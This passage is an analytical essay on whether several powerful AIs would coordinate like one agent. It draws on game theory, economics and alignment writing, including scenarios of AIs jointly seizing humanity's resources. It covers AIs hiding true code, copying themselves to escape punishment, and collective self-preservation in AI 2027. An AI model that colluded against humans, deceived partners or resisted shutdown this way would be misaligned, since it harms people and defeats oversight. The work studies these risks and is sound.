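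Their most useful result for A, B and C covers the case where each player could replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. The only stable outcomes without randomizing are then those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma everyone defects again. Besides reading the code that B has shown it, A therefore has to know that B is really running that code and can't swap it later.

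### Tests with language models

Researchers have begun to test how well current AI systems can use such transparency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names. Its accuracy was still 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't merely recognizing labels.

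Such accuracy would make only some deals possible. In the earlier example where A risks its 40 units to gain 4.44, A has to be more than 90% sure of its partners. Newer models can probably predict programs better than o4-mini did, but the programs in the test were short and not written to deceive.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with ten chances to submit new code. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they could rely on how the opponent had behaved. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate which kinds of agent would spread through a population, and found that being able to read code did not reliably lead to cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents told to cooperate and agents told to deceive could be stable. In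 a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximize their own payoff took over completely.

Natural language may work better than code for some purposes when strategies can read each other. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the three best entries in an older tournament, where programs could read each other, ignored the other programs' code and played at random. Glass therefore let players write their strategies in natural language. A player could share 60 units equally with another player or keep them all, and a language model decided what each player's document implied about the other. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with exactly those who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the units came last.

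Players gave up little by sharing in this game, because the payoffs had diminishing returns and the recipient of a share gained about five times what the giver lost. More importantly, the language model applied every document faithfully, so nobody could write one policy and follow another. The tournament shows what AIs might do if they had a reliable way to commit, but it doesn't show whether they would have one.

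Tests with larger groups are closer to the problem of A, B and C. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) covers 2,400 episodes in which language models formed coalitions, and introduces a prompting method meant to make the coalitions more stable. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents using this method reached a stable arrangement 73.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But "stable" means only that no single agent would gain by moving. B and C could still leave together, as they do in the example with the empty core. Program equilibrium also leaves out joint moves like this, because it considers one player changing its program at a time.

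### Whether AIs could enforce agreements cheaply

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that advanced AIs will be able to coordinate much more easily than humans. Two AIs might be able to show each other their motives and verifiably rewrite them, which people can't do. They might also jointly build a new AI to carry out their agreement and hand over their resources to it. Dai also argues, without relying on any particular method, that AI designers can try out many more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of those minds will be better at coordinating than humans are, and that competition will favor them.

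Critics have objected that an AI's goals may be impossible to read, because a neural network's goals, if it has any, may be spread across billions of parameters that also control everything else it does. Dai answered that an AI might be able to isolate the relevant parts, and that if not, AIs whose goals are easy to separate would outcompete the others because they could cooperate better. This reply assumes that AIs with separable goals would be almost as capable in other respects, but nobody knows whether that is true.

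Watching an AI's behavior is a poor substitute for reading its goals. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if one player can test another's program only on certain inputs, the other player can change what the program does on all other inputs without being noticed. A could test B thousands of times and still learn nothing about what B would do on the one occasion when it could win everything by betraying A.

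But A may not need to understand B. The AIs could hand their weapons to an enforcer they build together, like the one Hoffman described, and make it much simpler than themselves. They would need to understand the enforcer and be sure that nobody could tamper with it or build weapons elsewhere. The objection about unreadable goals, though strong against AIs that only promise to behave, is therefore weaker against AIs that can give up their power irreversibly.

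Other objections concern punishment. Humans have bodies, so it is hard for them to hide from the police. An AI that breaks an agreement might copy itself to computers all over the world, and its partners could never be sure they had found every copy. This matters less if the AI wants things in the physical world. Even if a copy of B survives on a hidden server, B has still lost its factories, and the threat of that loss might have been enough to make B keep the agreement. The threat is much weaker if B can rebuild its power from a single copy.

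An AI could also show its partners a false version of its code, or manipulate them by choosing which parts to reveal. Showing its real code is risky too, because a partner could use it to find weaknesses. Robin Hanson doubted that AIs will be vastly better at coordination, and observed that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

Neither side has shown that its view holds for the AIs people will build. Dai's general argument gives good reason to think that some AIs could eventually enforce agreements with few resources, but much less reason to think that the first AIs powerful enough to threaten humanity will be able to. If A, B and C reach that point with no reliable way to bind themselves, predictions about them should start by assuming that their agreements have to be self-enforcing, and their alliance could change whenever one of them grows.

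### Choosing which agreement to enforce

Being able to enforce an agreement doesn't determine which agreement the AIs will make. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that players using programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. If A, B and C seize humanity's 10 units, they could enforce a division in proportion to power, an equal division, or one that gives A almost everything, and each AI would prefer a different one.

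Experiments with contracts run into the same problem. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways to help language models cooperate, can enforce a contract, but the agents need a way to choose one. Each agent proposes a contract, and then they all vote. This works because the agents have already accepted the voting rule. A, B and C would first have to agree on how to vote, and A would presumably want votes in proportion to power.

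People disagree about whether bargaining or enforcement is the harder problem. One participant in an online discussion of Dai's claim thought bargaining was the main obstacle to human cooperation, citing children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and war. If both sides of a war knew who would win, they could agree to that result without fighting. Someone replied that they would still need enforcement. Suppose two countries both know that the stronger would win a war with probability 0.9. They could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could start the war anyway, so the weaker country's overall chance of survival would be 1% instead of 10%.

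Dai thought that in large organizations, too, most of the waste comes from people's inability to enforce agreements, such as an agreement to stop shirking or playing office politics. If that is right, AIs that could easily enforce agreements would lose much less to rivalry than humans do, even if they were no better at bargaining.

Better enforcement can also make bargaining more dangerous, because an AI can bind itself to a demand as well as to a deal. Suppose A sets up a system that will attack B unless A gets 6 of humanity's 10 units. Before learning of this, B sets up a system that will attack A unless B gets 5. The two demands exceed the total by one unit and neither AI can back down, so they go to war.

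## A fixed division of resources

A, B and C could avoid most later bargaining by dividing everything once. Each gets a permanent share to use as it likes and promises to leave the other shares alone. They never have to agree on anything after that, so a division is attractive to AIs that want very different things. For now, this example leaves out humanity and assumes that the AIs keep their promises. If they divide their 90 units in proportion to power, A gets 40, B gets 35 and C gets 15.

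A single AI could choose exactly the same division. Imagine one AI with 90 units that cares about A's goal, B's goal and C's goal, and spends $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ units on them. It maximizes

$$\frac{40}{90}\ln x_A + \frac{35}{90}\ln x_B + \frac{15}{90}\ln x_C$$

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so each further unit spent on a goal adds less than the one before. At the margin, another unit for A's goal adds 40/90 divided by $x_A$, and the other two goals follow the same rule. The AI does best when these marginal gains are equal, because otherwise it could gain by moving a unit from one goal to another. Each gain is 1/90 when the AI spends 40, 35 and 15 units on the three goals. Someone who saw only this division of resources couldn't tell whether one AI or three had decided on it.

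### A loses half its share

The match breaks as soon as something happens to one owner and not the others. Say a fire destroys half of A's 40 units.

| | Spent on A's goal | Spent on B's goal | Spent on C's goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fire, one AI or three | 40 | 35 | 15 | 90 |
| After the fire, three owners | 20 | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| After the fire, one AI | 31.1 | 27.2 | 11.7 | 70 |

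The single AI divides the remaining 70 units in the same proportions as before, regardless of whose factories burned. To match that division, B would have to give A 7.8 units and C would have to give A 3.3, and neither has any reason to.

A plain division fails the single-aim test. Giving the imaginary AI new weights of 20/70, 35/70 and 15/70 would make it choose 20, 35 and 15, as the group did, but that means picking its goal after seeing what the group did, and picking another after the next fire.

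A fixed division also makes it easier for outsiders to attack one goal. An enemy that objects only to A's goal can burn 20 units of A's factories and cut spending on that goal by 20. Against the single AI, the same attack would cut that spending by only 8.9, and the rest of the damage would fall on goals the enemy doesn't object to.

### Trade and insurance

Trade removes some differences between three owners and one AI. If A's territory has most of the uranium and B's has most of the lithium, then without trade, each would have too much of one metal and too little of the other. A single AI would send both metals wherever they were most useful, and trade has roughly the same effect. But trade can't make up for the fire, because A now has less to sell.

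Insurance can, if A buys it beforehand. Suppose everyone knows that the fire has a 10% chance, each AI's utility is the logarithm of the number of units it has, and the price of insurance settles at the level where each can buy or sell as much as it wants. A then pays one unit if there is no fire for every seven units it receives if there is one. Fair odds for a 10% risk would be one unit for every nine, but the insurers charge more because units are scarcer after a fire. A buys 10 units of cover, seven from B and three from C.

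| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 38.6 | 36 | 15.4 | 90 |
| Fire | 30 | 28 | 12 | 70 |

A gets three sevenths of the total in both cases, and the shares of B and C stay constant too. The three owners now spend like one AI whose weights are the same whether or not the factories burn. A's weight is slightly lower than 40/90, because A's holdings were the risky ones.

This insurance works only for losses that the AIs foresaw and can verify. A might hide its factories and claim that they burned, or stop taking care of them once they were insured. It might also have trouble collecting, because after a fire B and C would have 50 units to A's 20, so A couldn't force them to pay the 10 they owed. Unless the AIs had some way to bind themselves to pay, the division would stay at 20, 35 and 15.

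### When a market acts like one consumer

Economists have studied this question for decades, because many of their models replace an economy with a single "representative" consumer whose choices equal the sum of everyone's choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, reviewed the conditions that justify this and concluded that few economists would find them plausible.

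In one set of conditions, which goes back to the economist William Gorman, everyone has the same tastes, and anyone with twice as much money buys twice as much of everything. Total purchases then don't depend on who has the money. Another result, by Eisenberg, allows tastes to differ, as long as doubling someone's budget still doubles everything they buy and each person's share of total income never changes. The logarithm example met these conditions until the fire changed the shares.

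Gorman's conditions might hold for some outsiders and not for others. If A, B and C all spend half their resources on chips and half on energy, a chip manufacturer can treat them as one customer and ignore who owns what. But humanity presumably cares what the chips compute, which still depends on who owns them.

When neither set of conditions holds, the group can behave very unlike an agent. Even if each member is consistent, the group may, as Kirman explains, choose *x* when it could have had *y*, and later choose *y* when it could have had *x*. This can happen even if all the members have identical tastes and almost identical incomes, unless those tastes have the doubling property. So we can't safely assume that A, B and C approximate a single agent just because they are similar.

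Large and varied groups can be easier to predict. If many consumers each switch suddenly from one product to another, but at different prices, total demand changes smoothly. Similarly, the purchases of ten thousand varied AIs might follow a steadier pattern than those of three. But that steadiness comes from averaging and doesn't give the AIs a common aim.

In a looser sense, markets nearly always act like one agent. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximizes some weighted sum of the participants' utilities. George Constantinides later used a similar idea to replace many different investors with one composite investor, in a market where people can insure against everything. The weights depend on who owns what, so they can change when ownership changes. In the insurance example, the weights stayed fixed because the contract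 already covered the fire.

Kirman objects that an agent built from one market outcome matches only that outcome, and using it may give the wrong answer once a policy changes. He cites a study of rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rules affect only some investors, so a representative investor built before a rule change no longer represents the market afterwards. If humanity put an embargo on A alone, a model that had predicted the three AIs perfectly could fail in the same way.

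Even a representative that predicts every purchase can mislead. In an example by the economist Michael Jerison, the representative prefers one situation to another while every person it represents prefers the reverse. Humanity could study what three AIs buy, work out correctly what a single buyer with those habits would want, and offer a package that all three would reject. (This can't happen in the logarithm example, where anything that gives all three AIs more also raises the weighted sum.)

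*The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, by Jackson and Yariv, sets a stricter condition still: the representative must have the same kind of preferences as the members. This is hard to meet when members differ in patience. Suppose A counts a unit next year as worth 0.9 of a unit now, and a unit the year after as worth 0.81, while B counts them at 0.5 and 0.25. An equal compromise counts them at 0.7 and 0.53. A and B each discount at a steady rate, but an agent that did so and counted next year at 0.7 would count the year after at 0.49, so the compromise does not have the same kind of preferences as its members.

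### A market that nobody can exploit

*Why Subagents?* (2019), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers markets as a counterexample to the claim that anything that avoids losing money in circular trades must act as if it had a single utility function. The claim is supposed to follow from arguments such as that an agent that would pay to swap *x* for *y*, then *y* for *z*, then *z* for *x* loses money on every round. If the claim were true, one might expect competition to turn a market into a single agent.

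He starts with a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if everyone agrees. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so the committee refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It never trades in a cycle, so nobody can drain its money through repeated swaps. The committee prefers whichever pizza it already has, whereas a buyer who was indifferent between the two would swap freely.

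A market is similar, because its owners accept only trades that leave none of them worse off. The market's preferences then depend on how wealth is distributed, which an outsider who sees only prices may not know. For example, suppose A and B bet 10 units on whether there will be a solar storm. The group has 90 units before and after the bet, but they end up divided among its three members as either 50, 25 and 15 or 30, 45 and 15, and the group spends differently in each case. No outsider can get the group to return to its old spending pattern without compensating the winner, who would otherwise refuse. The group is therefore hard to exploit, even though it has no fixed utility function over the things an outsider can see.

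Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he credits Nate Soares with convincing him that he had left out contracts. In his new example, two people share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David get a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. They can do better by signing, before the offers arrive, a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Once neither uses those vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom,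 like a single person.

The general claim is that a group with such gaps in its preferences can gain by signing contracts until it acts like one utility maximizer. Being impossible to drain is therefore a weaker property than acting like one agent. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker arguing against Wentworth concedes that we can infer a group has a utility function only if it also avoids passing up free money.

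A, B and C could pass up a lot of free money if each vetoed every change that hurt it. An outsider who noticed could design the contract they lack, which a single agent wouldn't need, and charge them a fee for it. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that someone could do this in real markets.

The argument gives A, B and C a reason to turn their division into something closer to a single agent, but it doesn't show that they will. They might fail to agree on a contract. They might also disagree about which offers are coming, so that no pair of probabilities looks good to both, although bets or insurance could perhaps fix this. A reply to the essay objects that it considers only one way of making decisions, a short-sighted veto. Members who remembered what they had turned down, and refused to end up with anything worse, might avoid the loss while keeping their vetoes.

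### Racing for what nobody owns

A division covers only the resources the AIs include in it. Most of the universe belongs to nobody, so if A, B and C divide only what they already hold, each has a reason to reach the rest before the others do.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models where such a race leads. In the model, small ships called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, and each builds a colony that later launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. Hanson thinks these rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships traveling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

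Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, *M* the number it would have to launch for one to survive on average, *x* the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and *T* the time between them. The frontier ends up moving at the highest speed that colonies can sustain:

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{N}{M} \ge 1$$

To see why, imagine that five seeds from each colony survived. Some colonists could leave earlier, before their colony had grown as much, and launch fewer seeds. They would still have descendants, who would pull ahead of everyone else and take over the frontier. Others could then outrun them in the same way, and this would continue until an average of one seed per colony survived. A colony might convert much of a star system into a million ships and lose all but one. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling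 and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

A race for unclaimed resources can waste much of their value, even without interstellar travel. Suppose three AIs race to an asteroid worth 30 units, and each AI's chance of getting there first equals its share of the total spending on speed. If each spends what is best for itself given the others' spending, each spends about 6.7 units, and the race consumes 20 of the 30 units. With 20 AIs, it would consume 28.5. One AI that owned everything would send a single slow ship. A division that omits unclaimed resources therefore fails the conflict-cost test, even if no AI ever crosses a border.

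The AIs could divide the sky in advance and could probably watch each other's launches while everyone still lived close together. Distant colonies would be much harder to watch, and any that broke the agreement would reach new stars first. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the use of the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 model largely leaves out coordination among colonies, so it shows what happens if an agreement fails but is little help in estimating how likely failure is.

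### Harm across borders, and newcomers

Letting each owner use its share as it likes also works poorly when one owner's activities affect another's. Suppose A can gain 3 units by running a reactor whose waste makes B lose 5. A single AI wouldn't run the reactor, but under the division A will, unless B gives it between 3 and 5 units to stop. If such deals are easy to make and enforce, the result is as efficient as a single AI's choice. But A then has a reason to plan harmful reactors just to get resources from B in return for not building them.

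Some harms occur without anything physically crossing a border. If B wants nobody anywhere to make paperclips, A's paperclip factories harm B wherever they are. B would be fully satisfied only by a division that gives A nothing it can use.

Newcomers cause a different problem. A new AI, D, might appear with power of its own and no share in the division, demand 6 units, and threaten to do 4 units of damage to each of the three owners. A single AI that owned everything would lose 12 units by refusing, so it would at least consider giving up 6. None of the three owners would give up 6 units alone to avoid losing 4, and each would like the other two to meet the demand. Bostrom's singleton could settle this by reallocating territory, but a permanent division deliberately leaves nobody with the authority to do so.

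### One friendly owner

Humanity now returns to the example with its 10 units. The AIs have a reliable pact to respect each other's borders, but no rule about how to treat people. Humanity offers C 2 units for permission to live in a corner of C's territory, and C loses only 1 unit by giving up that corner. C accepts, and humanity keeps 8 units, whereas a single AI with 90 units would have taken all 10.

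C's help was worthless to humanity in a war, but here A and B have promised to stay out of C's territory, so the pact also protects anyone C shelters there. A and B could also offer refuge, and if all three compete to shelter humans, the price should fall toward 1 unit. A division in which each owner makes its own decisions about humans therefore fails the outsider test badly.

Humanity might not have to give anything up if one of the owners cares about people. If each of the three AIs has a 10% chance of being friendly, as assumed earlier, there is about a 27% chance that at least one is. That owner wouldn't have to win a war.

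A friendly system does have to own the land where people live, or be able to bring them to its own. If the division gave that land to A, A alone would decide what happened to them, because B and C have promised not to interfere. A friendly C could try to buy their passage, but A could name a high price. People are safe only while the owner of the land wants them there. If people ended up in all three territories, one group might flourish while another suffered terribly, and the friendly owner could not intervene without breaking the pact.

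The AIs could close this opening by adding a rule that nobody may shelter humans or trade with them. They might want such a rule even if they don't want humanity's property, because people living in C's territory could build a new AI that had never agreed to the division. Humanity would then face a single policy again, even though the AIs still used their shares for entirely different purposes.

### Would the same law protect people?

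Robin Hanson has long been more hopeful than most people who worry about AI that property rights can protect humans. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer and don't much care how the locals answer surveys about values. They want people they like, low prices, and protection from theft. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, humans could live well even if they owned only a tiny part of a vast economy. *Seek Peace, Not Values* repeats the argument, adding that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants.

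Others have argued that owning property might give AIs a reason not to want a revolution. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. *The case for AI property rights* adds that an AI with savings could lose them if the system that protects them collapsed. This applies even to an AI that wanted only paperclips, since it could work, invest and buy them.

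But A, B and C could cancel humanity's property rights and keep their own. Their decision would depend on how safe their own property would be afterwards. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. She gives two reasons why selfish agents might keep such a promise. First, anyone who tries to organize a majority against a minority has to approach many people, any of whom might report the plot. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, its members have to worry that they will be in the next minority to be robbed.

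In the example world, A would gain 4.44 units from a seizure, bringing its total to 44.44. If the precedent raised A's risk of later losing everything by more than 10 percentage points, A would do better to leave humanity alone. If humanity owned only 1 unit, an increase of about 1.1 percentage points would be enough to deter A. So being relatively poor might protect people, as long as the AIs regard human property as part of the same system as their own.

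Grace argues that they might not if there is an obvious line between humans and AIs. Everyone can then expect the AIs to end up on the same side, and robbing humans sets less of a precedent for robbing AIs. She therefore thinks humans would be safer with a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and in serious danger if different laws applied to humans and machines from the start. Her point about plots also depends on how many AIs there are. An AI that is one of three has only two others to persuade, while a million AIs would find it hard to keep the plan secret.

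Wei Dai replied to Hanson's retirement comparison in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). If AIs can merge their goals, they have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone a law that also covers humans. Working to preserve today's legal institutions would then probably be futile. Grace's argument from precedent also fails in that case, because if A, B and C have become one agent, no AI is left that could fear being the next victim.

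Dai's conclusion holds only if AIs can merge easily. One objection is that new technologies have rarely upset long-term trends in how people settle conflicts, and that AIs may get better at coordination only gradually. In that case, they would need something like property law for a while, and humanity's safety during that time would depend on whether the AIs recognized people as owners too.

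## Shared goals and merged goals

A, B and C would have no use for borders if they all wanted the same thing. They might want the same thing from the start, because companies trained them alike or because all three are copies of one program. Or they might start with different goals and merge them, as Dai expects AIs to do. Whether they would then count as one agent depends on what exactly they share.

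### Two ways to want the same thing

Copies of a program can have word-for-word identical goals and still be rivals. Suppose two copies, A and B, both have the goal "there should be as many paperclips as possible". It doesn't matter to this goal who makes the paperclips, so if B is better at making them, A will hand over all its resources and let B switch it off. Now suppose the goal is "I should control as much as possible". "I" refers to A in A's goal and to B in B's, so the two compete for control, like two candidates who both want to be president.

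Humanity's offer of 5 units to A separates the two cases.

| What A wants | If A refuses and the AIs seize all 10 units | If A takes 5 units and changes sides | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many units as possible for the goal all three AIs share | 100 | 95 | Refuses |
| As many units as possible for itself | 44.44 | 45 | Accepts |

With a shared goal for the world, A turns the offer down for the same reason a single AI would. Humanity's threat against A fails too. So Hoffman's assumption that agents with the same utility function count as one had better not include selfish copies. (Strictly speaking, it doesn't. A's utility is highest when A controls everything and B's is highest when B does, so they have different utility functions that happen to share a description.)

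Nobody knows which kind of goal training would give to copies of a very advanced AI. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) guess that the answer differs between individual copies and the group. Individual copies of their AI, Agent-4, don't mind being shut down, because it happens routinely during research. But the collective and its medium-sized subdivisions do try to preserve themselves and gain influence. If that guess is right, the rivalry between copies could reappear between subdivisions that each want to survive.

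Goals that start out the same can also diverge. *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, a 2021 essay, argues that an AI spread over a large area will tend to split into several agents. An advanced AI has to keep learning, and it can learn some things only from local data. Moving data takes time and energy, so different parts of the AI know different things at any given moment. According to the essay, these parts will come to act like separate individuals. Its example is an AI that sends part of itself to a distant corner of the universe. When the part returns, each side may suspect the other of plotting against it and may withhold information relevant to its own security.

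The essay doesn't claim that the argument is sufficient, and the step from different knowledge to different goals looks weak. A probe that discovers a new kind of star has no obvious reason to stop wanting paperclips. But suspicion can do harm even when it is mistaken. Suppose B returns from a long journey, and A thinks there is a 5% chance that B has changed and would use A's security codes to take all 40 of A's units. A would then expect to lose 2 units on average by sharing the codes, so it shares them only if it expects to gain more than that.

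### One goal, different information

Suppose that nothing has drifted, and A and B are sure of it. They can still make mistakes that one well-informed agent wouldn't. Economists have studied such groups since the 1950s under the name "team theory", for instance in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (Marschak and Radner, 1958). Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The economist Theodore Groves points out that a team in the standard version has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. They therefore have no reason to lie or hold out for a bigger share.

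For example, suppose A and B can each build half of a power station, at separate sites. The finished station is worth a net 10 units to their shared goal, but it works only if the ground is sound at both sites. Each useless half wastes 4 units. Each site has an 80% chance of being sound, and each AI can inspect only its own. If they can't exchange messages, the best plan is for each to build exactly when its own site is sound.

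| Sites | Probability | One AI that sees both sites | A and B without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 64% | 10 | 10 |
| One sound | 32% | 0 | −4 |
| Neither sound | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 6.4 | 5.12 |

A message would close the gap if it arrived quickly. If waiting for it lowers the pair's payoff by 1 unit, they should wait, because 5.4 is better than 5.12. If waiting lowers it by 2 units, they should build without the message and accept that a half will occasionally be useless. Marschak and Radner analyzed this trade-off between timely and complete information, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026).

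A and B could also get stuck with a worse plan. If neither intends to build, neither gains by building alone, so they earn nothing. The same thing happens in Jørgensen and colleagues' counterexample, where two agents with the same payoffs both choose 0. Team theorists call a plan "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve it alone. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) summarizes when such a plan is also the best one for the whole team. If nobody's information depends on what the others do, it may be enough for costs to be convex, meaning that a blend of two plans never costs more than the average of the two. Half a power station is worse than the average of a whole one and none, so this result doesn't apply to A and B, and they have to choose their rules together in advance.

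The table doesn't rule out that A and B are equivalent to one agent, because it compares them with an AI that sees both sites at once. According to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), the fundamental difference between a team and a central decision-maker is that the team's members can't share their information. But a single AI with a camera at each site and a slow link between them would have the same problem. A team that has chosen its rules well does no worse than a single agent whose parts are in the same places and whose messages take as long. Humanity could jam the messages in either case, and bribery wouldn't work on the team or the single AI.

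Agents with a fast link may still fail to share the right facts. *TeamGym* (2026) is a test and training environment for this problem, in which language models share a payoff but hold different information. An agent with limited attention may fail to find the important part of a long document, or to pass it on, even though it has the document and is trying to help.

### Trade or merge

AIs with different goals face more obstacles to acting as one. Dai's *trade or merge?* (July 2008) compares their options with those of two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds others, because managers and employees don't always do what the owners want.

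Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it all their information and assets. The new AI would have no private interests, so its makers would only have to check it once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

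If A, B and C did this with weights proportional to their power, the result could be the single AI from the fire example, for which it doesn't matter whose factories burn. B and C would no longer exist as separate AIs, so they would have no insurance claims to dispute.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all rewrite themselves to want the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. Groups would keep combining this way until only two were left, and he doubted that the last two could find a third party. In the example world, C could watch while A and B rewrote themselves. But when that pair wanted to join with C, only humanity would be left to check, and it has 10 units of power and can't read the AIs' code. The problem is less serious for AIs that build a successor together, if each side can inspect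 the construction for itself.

### Harsanyi's formula

Dai's weighted average has a famous argument behind it. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if certain conditions hold. For A, B and C, that means

$$W = w_A U_A + w_B U_B + w_C U_C$$

where *W* is the merged AI's utility function and the weights aren't negative. The conditions are:

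- Each of the three AIs maximizes its expected utility.
- The merged AI also maximizes expected utility.
- They all assign the same probabilities to events.
- Whenever all three AIs like one option at least as much as another, so does the merged AI.

A graph shows why weighted sums keep turning up. With only A and B, each possible policy is a point on the graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. If the AIs can also choose between policies by lottery, they can reach every point on the line between any two policies, so the region of possible results has no dents in its edge. This means that at any point on the upper right edge, where neither AI can gain unless the other loses, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

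The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A policy that serves only A is also on the edge of the region, but B would never agree to it.

The shape of the utility functions matters at least as much as the weights. With the logarithms from the fire example and weights in proportion to power, each goal gets a share equal to its weight. If utility instead rises by the same amount with every unit, the merged AI gets the most from a unit by spending it on the goal with the highest weight, so it spends all 90 units on A's. Suppose C is the only one of the three that cares about people. With the logarithms, people have an advocate's share of 15 units after the merger. With the straight lines they get nothing, although C's goal has the same weight as before. (C would presumably see this coming and refuse to merge.)

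### Paperclips, staples and a coin

Dai found problems with his own proposal two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In his first example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe turns into its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

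Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a merged AI that adds their utilities with equal weights. It can choose either a 90% chance of reaching 60% paperclips or an 89% chance of reaching 60% staples, so it will always make paperclips. The staple AI knows this and refuses to merge. It might agree to a 50/50 lottery between the two projects, but the merged AI wouldn't hold one, because an agent that maximizes expected utility values a lottery at the average of its outcomes. Here that is 0.895, which is less than the 0.9 it gets from paperclips. Changing the weights doesn't help much. With slightly more weight on staples, the merged AI always makes staples, and at the one setting in between, it is indifferent between the two.

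But the AIs could hold the lottery first, flipping a coin to decide whether to build an AI that wants only paperclips or one that wants only staples. Before the flip, the paperclip AI has a 45% chance of success and the staple AI 44.5%, which is much better for both than a war they expect to ruin them. Critch (2017) allows for this with a machine that picks one policy at random before it receives any information and then sticks to it.

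This reply mostly works, because after the flip the new AI would look like an ordinary agent with one goal. But the loser of the flip has an incentive to back out, so the AIs have to hand over their assets before they see the result, or find some other way to make it binding. The agreement to flip also came from two AIs bargaining, not from an agent that maximizes a weighted sum, so Dai was right that the process of merging doesn't fit standard decision theory, even if its product does.

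### Two guesses at a safe

A coin flip can't solve the problem in Dai's second example, where the AIs have different beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to either AI, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is.

If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so both try. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each guess a 45% chance. It expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying one, less than the 2 it would cost, and leaves the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge. (Dai's 45% treats each AI as giving the other's guess no chance at all. Even if each gave it the whole of the remaining 10%, the average would be only 50%, and 1.5 is still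 less than 2.)

The merged AI may not be the one making the mistake. A lock has one combination, so at most one of the guesses is right. If the contents go to whoever opens the safe, the separate AIs spend 4 units between them to win at most 3. Anyone who counted their utilities equally would tell them both to keep their money, whichever AI is right. But each AI thinks the other is about to waste a dollar, and neither will join a merger that stops it from making what it considers a good investment.

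### Weight for the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a merged machine has to do if its makers have different beliefs and none of them should be able to gain without another losing. It has to judge how well an action serves each maker by that maker's own beliefs. It also has to give more weight over time to the maker whose beliefs better predict what it observes. After an observation *o*, the machine for two players maximizes

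$$w_1 P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\, E_2[U_2 \mid o]$$

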